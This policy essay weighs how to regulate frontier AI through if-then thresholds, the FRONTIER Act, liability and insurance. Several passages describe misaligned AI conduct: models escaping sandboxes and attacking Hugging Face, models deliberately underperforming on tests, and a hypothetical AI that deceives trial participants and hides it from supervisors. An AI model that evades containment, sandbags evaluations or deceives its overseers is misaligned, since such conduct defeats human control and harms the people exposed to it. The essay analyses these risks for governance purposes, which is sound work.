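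The government published no evidence that the safeguards had failed. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. Later that month, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they were right, Amazon had found a way around the safeguards, but it did not give access to the dangerous part of the model's capability.

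The legal basis was also weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, under a separate regulation, covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians.

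It is doubtful that someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that giving a foreign laboratory access to a model may amount to handing over the technology, because the laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

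The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity, and the department could reimpose the restrictions if it broke these commitments. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to selected partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that companies can hardly call the scheme voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. By October the administration still had not published the framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *Lawfare*, in *The Many Open Questions About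 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The episode shows that a government can act on a capability within days. It also shows why advocates of early action want a statute. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and rests on technical facts. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She thinks officials could do the same for automated hacking.

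The Atlantic Council wants the government to make a written finding, send it to Congress within 48 hours and let any emergency order expire after 30 days unless new evidence supports it. These limits seem sensible. But the finding would have to show "broad, ongoing harm", so officials could issue an order only after the damage had started.

### Catastrophes of unknown probability

The most serious objection to acting early is that officials could use a possible catastrophe to justify almost anything if they never had to show how likely it was. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee a new model before an election and denies it to the other's. Calculating expected deaths does little to prevent abuse, because an official who can choose the probability can defend either a modest rule or a total ban. For a catastrophe that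 would kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives if the chance is one in a million and 800 million if it is one in ten.

Defenders of the weak principle can reply that officials must prove that the model has a dangerous capability. A test can show whether a model can break into a well-defended network, even if nobody knows how likely it is to do so unprompted. Defenders would also match the rule to the evidence, so a worrying result might justify further tests and a short delay but not a permanent ban. They can also include unchecked government control over AI among the possible catastrophes to be weighed. This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to regulate, and that requires at least a rough idea of how likely they are to lead to harm.

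In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate predictions. Insurers can price fire cover because many houses have burned down, but there is no similar record of civilisations losing control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates.

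Surveys give this case some support. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control the AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that the wording probably influenced the answers a good deal.

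Advocates of early action reply that a legislator who waits is also relying on a probability, even if she never writes it down, as the inequality for waiting shows. Engineers have estimated the chance of disasters even when they had little past data. In 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, a US government study calculated the chance of a reactor meltdown from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. But nobody has a comparable list of parts, with records of how often each fails, for calculating the chance that a model escapes.

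Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that estimates of extinction risk are too imprecise to determine how strict a law should be. Legislators can still prefer rules that would make sense whether the chance of extinction was 0.1% or 10%. Requiring incident reports would probably make sense at either figure, but a ban on training larger models would be much harder to defend at 0.1%.

Acting on exaggerated fears can also kill people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Exaggerated fears of AI might similarly delay a drug by years or let criminals find a software flaw first. Anthropic warned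 that the standard behind the June order would essentially halt new releases if the government applied it to every developer, because every developer's safeguards have some holes.

Advocates of early action can answer that the harm a restriction does depends on its design. A 19-day suspension does far less damage than closing power stations permanently, and a legislature can put an end date on any restriction. Their argument that delay, unlike catastrophe, is reversible is weaker. Patients whom a useful model could have saved may die while regulators hold it back, and nobody will be able to identify them.

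## The case for rules that gather evidence and tighten on a trigger

Some people would write strict rules now but leave most of them inactive at first. Developers would have to test their models and disclose the results from the start. Heavier duties, such as stronger containment or a halt to training, would apply only after a trigger that legislators had defined in advance. The trigger could be an event, such as a model escaping its sandbox, or a test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability.

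A town beside a river might decide in summer to evacuate if the water reaches four metres. Residents who expect a flood and those who don't can both accept that rule, and the town won't have to debate whether to evacuate while the river is rising.

The same reasoning could bring together people who disagree about the danger from AI. In the earlier illustration, a rule cost $1 billion a year, and someone who put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1% rejected it because it would prevent only $0.25 billion of expected harm. Suppose instead that testing costs $50 million a year, and that the $1 billion part applies only in years when a model has crossed a threshold, which the sceptic thinks has a 5% chance of happening. The expected yearly cost is then

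$50 million + 0.05 × $1 billion = $100 million

and the sceptic should accept the rule. But this assumes that the tests catch every dangerous model. If they miss more than 60% of the risk, the rule prevents less than $100 million of harm a year and the sceptic should reject it again.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must either have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Anthropic had adopted such a policy in 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own.

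A rule of this kind for evasion of control might work as follows, with invented numbers. The regulator first sets a threshold, which a model crosses if it can get from a sealed test environment to the open internet without help at least once in 100 attempts. Before the developer uses a new model internally, outside testers put it in a copy of the company's sandbox, tell it to get out and let it try 300 times. They give that instruction because they are measuring whether the model can escape, not how likely it is to try unprompted.

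If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must either run it only on machines with no internet connection or install monitoring that catches 99 out of 100 staged escapes and cuts the model off within a minute. A developer with neither safeguard may use the model only for further isolated testing, and pays a daily fine if it continues other uses. The safeguard would have to cover tests as well as ordinary use, since the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test.

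Legislators have been vaguest about the last step, the consequence of crossing a threshold. The main federal bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make large developers publish their risk thresholds, assess each model against them and review the results before deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. Developers would have to comply with their published frameworks, but the section on frameworks does not itself forbid the release of a model that crosses a threshold. Whether release is forbidden would depend on what the developer wrote and on minimum requirements that a new Commerce Department official would set.

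Someone also has to choose which capabilities deserve a threshold. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests concentrating on abilities that let people do harm that was previously impossible or open only to a few well-funded groups, such as designing a pathogen without much scientific training. He would exclude deepfakes, which he sees as a more convincing version of an old trick. He admits that some cases are debatable. For example, AI systems can infer from a person's searches that they are ill. He considers this a new kind of intrusion, but others might call it a worse version of an old one.

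### The California Report

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science", and the experts he convened had to decide what counts as evidence about a danger that has not yet appeared. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) included modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases, as well as observed harm. Policymakers in medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of testing AI was too immature for that, so AI policymakers had to reason carefully from a wider range of sources. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's three leaders.

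This is a significant concession to advocates of early action, because it means there can be evidence of a risk before anyone has been harmed. It also lets in weak evidence, since a simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Weak evidence matters less when it is used to support a disclosure rule than a ban, and most of what Bommasani and colleagues recommended was disclosure. They wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices and tests. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful events. They called their approach "trust but verify". They agreed with Ball that early choices constrain later ones. He saw this as a reason to hold off, but they saw it as a reason to assess risks early, while developers could still change their designs.

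They did not endorse any bill, but Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, three weeks after the final report came out, and said he was following its recommendations. The bill required developers of highly capable models to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Newsom signed it that September. The law leaves out an important part of "verify", because developers must say how much they used outside evaluators but do not have to use any.

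SB 53 therefore collects evidence but does little to tighten the rules in response. If a developer reports that its model has escaped, no heavier duties apply automatically, and the legislature would have to pass another law to impose them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A trigger based on a model's properties has to describe the right property. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that legislators probably can't do this well and should regulate large AI developers as companies. The paper, which Ball wrote before he joined the Trump administration, shows how far he had moved from simply waiting.

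They objected mainly to the computation threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that reasons before answering, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little training computation for SB 1047 to cover it. Computation is also hard to count. Developers now train models on text that other models generate, so legislators would have to decide whether the computation behind that text counts, and how to treat training runs that fail and restart. If a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a successor below the threshold, legislators would also have to decide whether the successor is covered.

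A statute could name dangerous capabilities directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought researchers disagreed too much about how to define and measure them. These capabilities would also tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A law that applied only after someone had identified a dangerous capability would not help anyone find it.

They proposed to trigger regulation by something like a company's annual spending on AI research. The companies that spend billions will probably be among the first to reach a dangerous capability, whatever technique they use, so legislators would not need to predict the technique. In the United States this would cover five to ten firms. Banking regulators similarly supervise the bank, because its products change too quickly for a statute to list. Regulators of AI companies could also examine risks that aren't tied to a particular model,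 such as whether an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems.

Spending is a good basis for deciding whom to watch, but it does not show when a model has become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan left open what the duties should be, so a legislature that took their advice would still need thresholds if it wanted the rules to tighten. A spending trigger could also miss a cheap breakthrough. Frazier took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built an advanced model at comparatively low cost, as a sign that many more groups could build frontier models.

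The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for larger ones. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties, even though it might be using a dangerous model internally.

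The new Commerce official could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, as Newsom warned in his veto, Congress would have to act again.

### The triggers proposed in 2026

Four proposals place the burden of proof on different people. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In October Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then outlined principles for a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

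| Proposal | What must be shown | By whom | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's controls work as intended | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board |
| FRONTIER Act (to stop a model) | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce, in a written finding | The developer, at a hearing if it asks for one, and later a court |
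| Anthropic's draft bill (to stop a model) | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington, before any suspension |
| Amodei's November plan | The developer has assessed its model's risks and had it tested | The developer, with outside auditors and evaluators | The government, which could block risky training |

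The accord is the weakest of the four. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common auditor or testing method. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" could also approve a company whose controls were intended to do very little. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still called the accord a positive step in many ways. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law over time might make sense, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

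Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model quickly. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides the danger is too urgent. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department then has 30 days to decide, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

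Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose its model for about six weeks before a judge looked at the case. That is more than twice as long as Anthropic lost Fable 5 in June. Anthropic would at least have learned why, because the Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and share the information behind it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That would probably have made the June order harder to issue, though officials might have relied on another national security ground.

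Anthropic's draft would instead require the department to persuade a judge first. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

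Anthropic's position has moved a long way since 2024, when the company objected to enforcement before harm. In June 2026 its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving officials the power to prevent or discourage a model's release if the risk of catastrophe was significant. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted mandatory testing that month for loss of control, among other dangers. He thought serious risks from models acting on their own might be close, so he asked for stricter rules as his estimate of what the models could do rose.

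Amodei's November plan goes further because part of it requires no proof of danger. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it speeds up the research, and Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself. If a wait turns out to be unnecessary, the developer has lost up to three months of research help from that model, which is a serious loss when competitors are close behind.

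Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft also seem to conflict over state law. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. The FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois.

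Neither bill was law by early December. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and told a broadband industry conference that the process was "frustratingly slow".

### Who sets the thresholds

Developers know the most about their models, so legislators tend to let them write their own thresholds. A company that wants to release a model can then set the threshold just above what the model can do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that any developer could game a required risk report. He complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with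 SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

The FRONTIER Act contains a partial answer. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The verifier would apply that standard regardless of the developer's own thresholds. But the developer would choose the verifier, much as banks chose the agencies that gave high ratings to their mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models proved unsafe, but victims could hardly ever sue the verifier, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from liability except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

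Giving officials control of the thresholds creates a different problem. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plan discussed aligning AI at length but never addressed aligning the regulators who could switch it off. The worry is fair after the June order, but it applies less to a published threshold than to an official's discretion, because outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a published threshold.

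### What tests can miss

In the example above, a model that never escaped in 300 attempts would probably have an escape rate below 1%. If the rate were 1%, it would get through 300 attempts without escaping only about 5% of the time. But a model that escaped once in 10,000 attempts on average would pass that test 97% of the time. If agents running on it made 100,000 attempts a day, about ten of those attempts would succeed. Most agents would have no reason to try, but the test does not measure how many would.

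Models may also perform below their ability in a test, either because they underperform deliberately or because the testers have not found the best way to use them. A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level of capability it considers dangerous and repeating the test when better tools appear. It can also use events, such as an actual escape, as a second trigger. An escape would show that a model can evade control even if the tests had missed it, but the company has to notice it and report it.

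The strength of a testing rule also depends on whether the agency has enough staff to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, because CAISI could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if the tests were late. The institute thought government assessment might still be practical because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

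### Commitments that weaken as models approach them

The record of voluntary if-then commitments is poor. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer covered some attacks by sophisticated insiders, about a week before releasing the first model protected under that standard. In February 2026, *Time* reported that the company had dropped the central promise of its safety policy, to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Its executives argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

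Some revision is reasonable, because a company that writes a safeguard years before the model exists will get details wrong, as Anthropic found with its own early policy. But a promise gives very little assurance if the company drops it once it becomes hard to keep.

Defenders of if-then rules can reply that this is a reason to put them in a statute. If every developer must stop at the same threshold, none falls behind a domestic competitor by stopping, though foreign developers would still be free to continue. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer change its framework if it published a justification within 30 days. That would make it public when a developer weakened its framework, but would not prevent it from doing so unless the federal minimum requirements were strict enough.

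### Whether "imminent" comes too late

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. An evaluator might find that a model can escape its sandbox but not know when, or whether, it will. If the law requires a catastrophe to be imminent, that finding may not be enough for the government to act.

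The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. Read literally, it would let the Secretary stop a model that posed a material risk today of a disaster next year. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant "imminent" to limit that power, and a judge might agree.

The June order against Fable 5 showed that there are good reasons to set a high standard for shutting a model down. But that standard is too high for milder measures. The July attack injured nobody, and the government probably could not have suspended OpenAI's models over it under either bill. A rule requiring an independent test of the company's containment after any escape would have applied at once, even without proof that something worse was coming.

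## The case for liability in place of advance rules

Some people would let developers build whatever they like and make them pay for any damage their models cause. Officials would then not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous or which precautions are worth the money. Developers would decide, because they know the most about their own models, and the prospect of paying would give them a reason to decide carefully.

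In September 2026 this idea attracted people who disagree about much else. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, all endorsed the view that AI companies are liable when their models go rogue, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*

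Sacks used liability as an argument against advance approval of models. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" and could slow down without the government's permission. Khan emphasised that officials could already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. Huang said "We don't need any new laws" (Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*), but he also said that if the laboratories had no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*). A shutdown would be a more drastic advance measure than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

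The law professor Gabriel Weil has worked out the idea in the most detail. A developer keeps the profits from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk, which economists call a negative externality. Governments can tax some externalities, such as carbon emissions, because scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to climate change, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued that the risk an AI model adds, by contrast, is hard to estimate in advance, but investigators can often trace damage to a model afterwards, so it makes sense to have the developer pay once the damage has occurred.

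Weil also thinks liability would encourage more safety research than advance rules would. An agency can order companies to take known precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliable. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better precautions. This works only under strict liability, since a company can usually defeat a negligence claim by following established practice.

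Unlike the advocates of waiting, Weil wants legislators to act now. Companies change their behaviour because they expect to pay damages, and judges can't announce their rulings in advance. The European Union's strict product-liability rules, for example, start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But those rules add to the EU's AI Act rather than replace it.

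### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard way to choose between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (*Journal of Legal Studies*, 1984). He asked who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers clearly know more than regulators because they have the model, the logs and the test results. But their advantage is smaller for evasion of control than for most industrial risks, because developers are often surprised too, as OpenAI was in July. Governments may also know things that developers do not, such as which power grids are easiest to break into.

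An AI company could easily pay for the damage from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but not for the damage from a worm that shut down hospitals in several countries.

A company may also avoid a lawsuit because victims cannot sue over an intrusion they don't know about. Of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, at most one could have sued if Anthropic had not disclosed the intrusions. A company that expects only a third of its victims to sue will count only a third of the harm.

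Liability looks cheaper than advance rules when accidents are rare, because a court case costs nothing until somebody sues, while an agency pays its inspectors every year. But an agency that supervised about five frontier laboratories would not need to be large, and a trial about why a model did something would be slow and need expensive experts. At a 2023 hearing on AI, Senator Josh Hawley asked witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, as he recalls in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026).

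Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. By the same tests, liability suits small intrusions by AI models fairly well but is a poor fit for a serious loss of control.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts this into mathematics. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, the chance of an accident is p(x), and the accident would do harm h. Society is best off if the company chooses the x that minimises

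x + p(x) × h

But if the company has assets y, and the chance that victims sue is q, the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two formulas are the same and the company takes the right amount of care without any regulation. If q is below 1, or y is below h, it takes too little.

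Regulators in the model are handicapped instead by being unable to tell companies apart, so they set one standard to suit the average company. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. This problem matters less for frontier AI, because a regulator could examine five laboratories one at a time.

Shavell found that it is usually best to use both liability and regulation. The riskiest companies do more than the standard requires because they fear lawsuits, so the government can set the standard lower than it otherwise would. But if companies are unlikely enough to be sued, or have little enough to lose, liability adds nothing to regulation.

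This supports Marcus, who agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that liability makes regulation unnecessary. He points out that aviation has both. Hawley has since come to support both as well.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages that a court might award. Suppose that an escaped model could do $1,000 billion of damage, that its developer has assets of $100 billion, and that a precaution would cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%. On average, the precaution saves society

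0.005 × $1,000 billion = $5 billion a year

The company can't lose more than it has, so it saves only

0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion a year

If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, taking it would gain society $3 billion but lose the company $1.5 billion. A company that cared only about money would therefore not take it, even under perfectly enforced strict liability. The company would need at least $400 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

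Weil argued in the magazine Noema that once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the accident gets any bigger. The developer in the example would treat a disaster costing $10 trillion just like one costing $100 billion.

A high market value may be little help, because much of it reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and those expectations could vanish on the day an AI company's model caused a catastrophe. The threat of prison would still deter an executive whose company had no money left, which is one reason to take Huang's mention of criminal liability seriously. But some prosecutions require proof that the company intended harm, and the law professor Ryan Calo told The New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express republished, that intent might be difficult to prove.

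### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe, through punitive damages. Courts add these to a victim's compensation, usually to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would also have courts add them after a smaller accident that the company can afford to pay for, if the accident suggests that something much worse could have happened.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. The jury would divide that sum among the participants, giving each $20 million on top of $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

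In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024), he gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of catastrophes too large for any court to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved such injuries would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would cut it by only 10%. EA is the average of this figure over all the injuries.

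A patient whom the system deceived would therefore receive much more than a customer whose flight it booked for the wrong day, since fixing the booking error would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Under the formula, a company also can't save on punitive damages just by having fewer small accidents, because the total stays at N unless the company reduces the risk of catastrophe or eliminates the small accidents altogether.

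This would fix the incentive in the earlier example. A 1% yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If courts charged the company that amount on average, through smaller cases, the precaution would cut its yearly bill to $5 billion, so the company would have good reason to spend $2 billion on it.

But the awards have to be larger if the smaller cases are rare. If one occurs every year, an award of $10 billion is enough. If one occurs every 20 years, the award has to be $200 billion, which is twice what the company owns, so the company is judgment-proof again.

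Juries would also struggle to estimate N. Weil suggests that, for each route to catastrophe, evaluators estimate the chance that the system could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 10% and 2%, the risk would be 0.2%, as in the drug trial. But if the company's expert put the second chance at 0.2% and the plaintiffs' expert put it at 20%, the punitive damages could range from $200 million to $20 billion.

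Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before they have seen how the system fails. That is true, but a regulator can often see that a precaution is sensible without knowing whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%, whereas a jury has to set a specific sum. Weil also wants the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it beforehand, without raising the estimate because an accident happened. The accident would then help mainly by showing experts which dangers to study.

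American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks such damages are more likely to come through legislation.

A statute could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional guarantee of due process. The award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it said that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case, as almost everyone in Weil's catastrophe would be. Weil's best precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which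 the Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

The most fundamental objection is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller case to warn of it. Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly if companies expected such warnings to be rare. The intrusions of 2026 suggest that hacking by AI models does produce warnings. But a model that behaved well until it was capable of serious damage would give victims nothing to sue over beforehand. Companies might also work hard to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, which is why Weil puts so much weight on EP.

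Liability would not cover some harms. If one laboratory publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a worried rival then rushes out a dangerous model, the rival's victims can't realistically sue the first laboratory. Weil thinks this may justify direct regulation of openly released models.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer with its own money at stake would want evidence that the model was safe. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model.

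Insurance could fix the judgment-proof problem if the policy were big enough. Suppose the company in the example had to buy $300 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, and the insurer could check whether it had taken the precaution. The precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by 0.005 × $300 billion, or $1.5 billion a year, and the insurer could lower the premium by that much. Together with the $0.5 billion the company saves directly, this would just cover the precaution's $2 billion cost.

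However, nobody is likely to sell $300 billion of cover. The whole compensation pool for American nuclear accidents is about $16 billion. If the insurer could not see whether the company had taken the precaution, insurance would make matters worse by creating what economists call moral hazard. The company would pay the same premium either way and would have less to lose from an accident.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can reduce harm by inspecting their customers, charging careless ones more, refusing to cover some activities and paying for safety research. But some insurers have charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped companies hide information.

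Trout found that insurers can do the most good where other pressures are weak. A company whose product injures its buyers loses sales, so it already has a reason to be careful. A catastrophe that mostly hurts strangers puts less of this pressure on the company, and people also tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen. This partly answers Sacks's argument that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. The market does so when the victims are customers, but Hugging Face was attacked during an internal test.

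According to Trout, frontier AI has several of the features that make insurance promising. Founders are often overconfident, companies are racing for market share, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. An accident like the one at Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including the careful companies.

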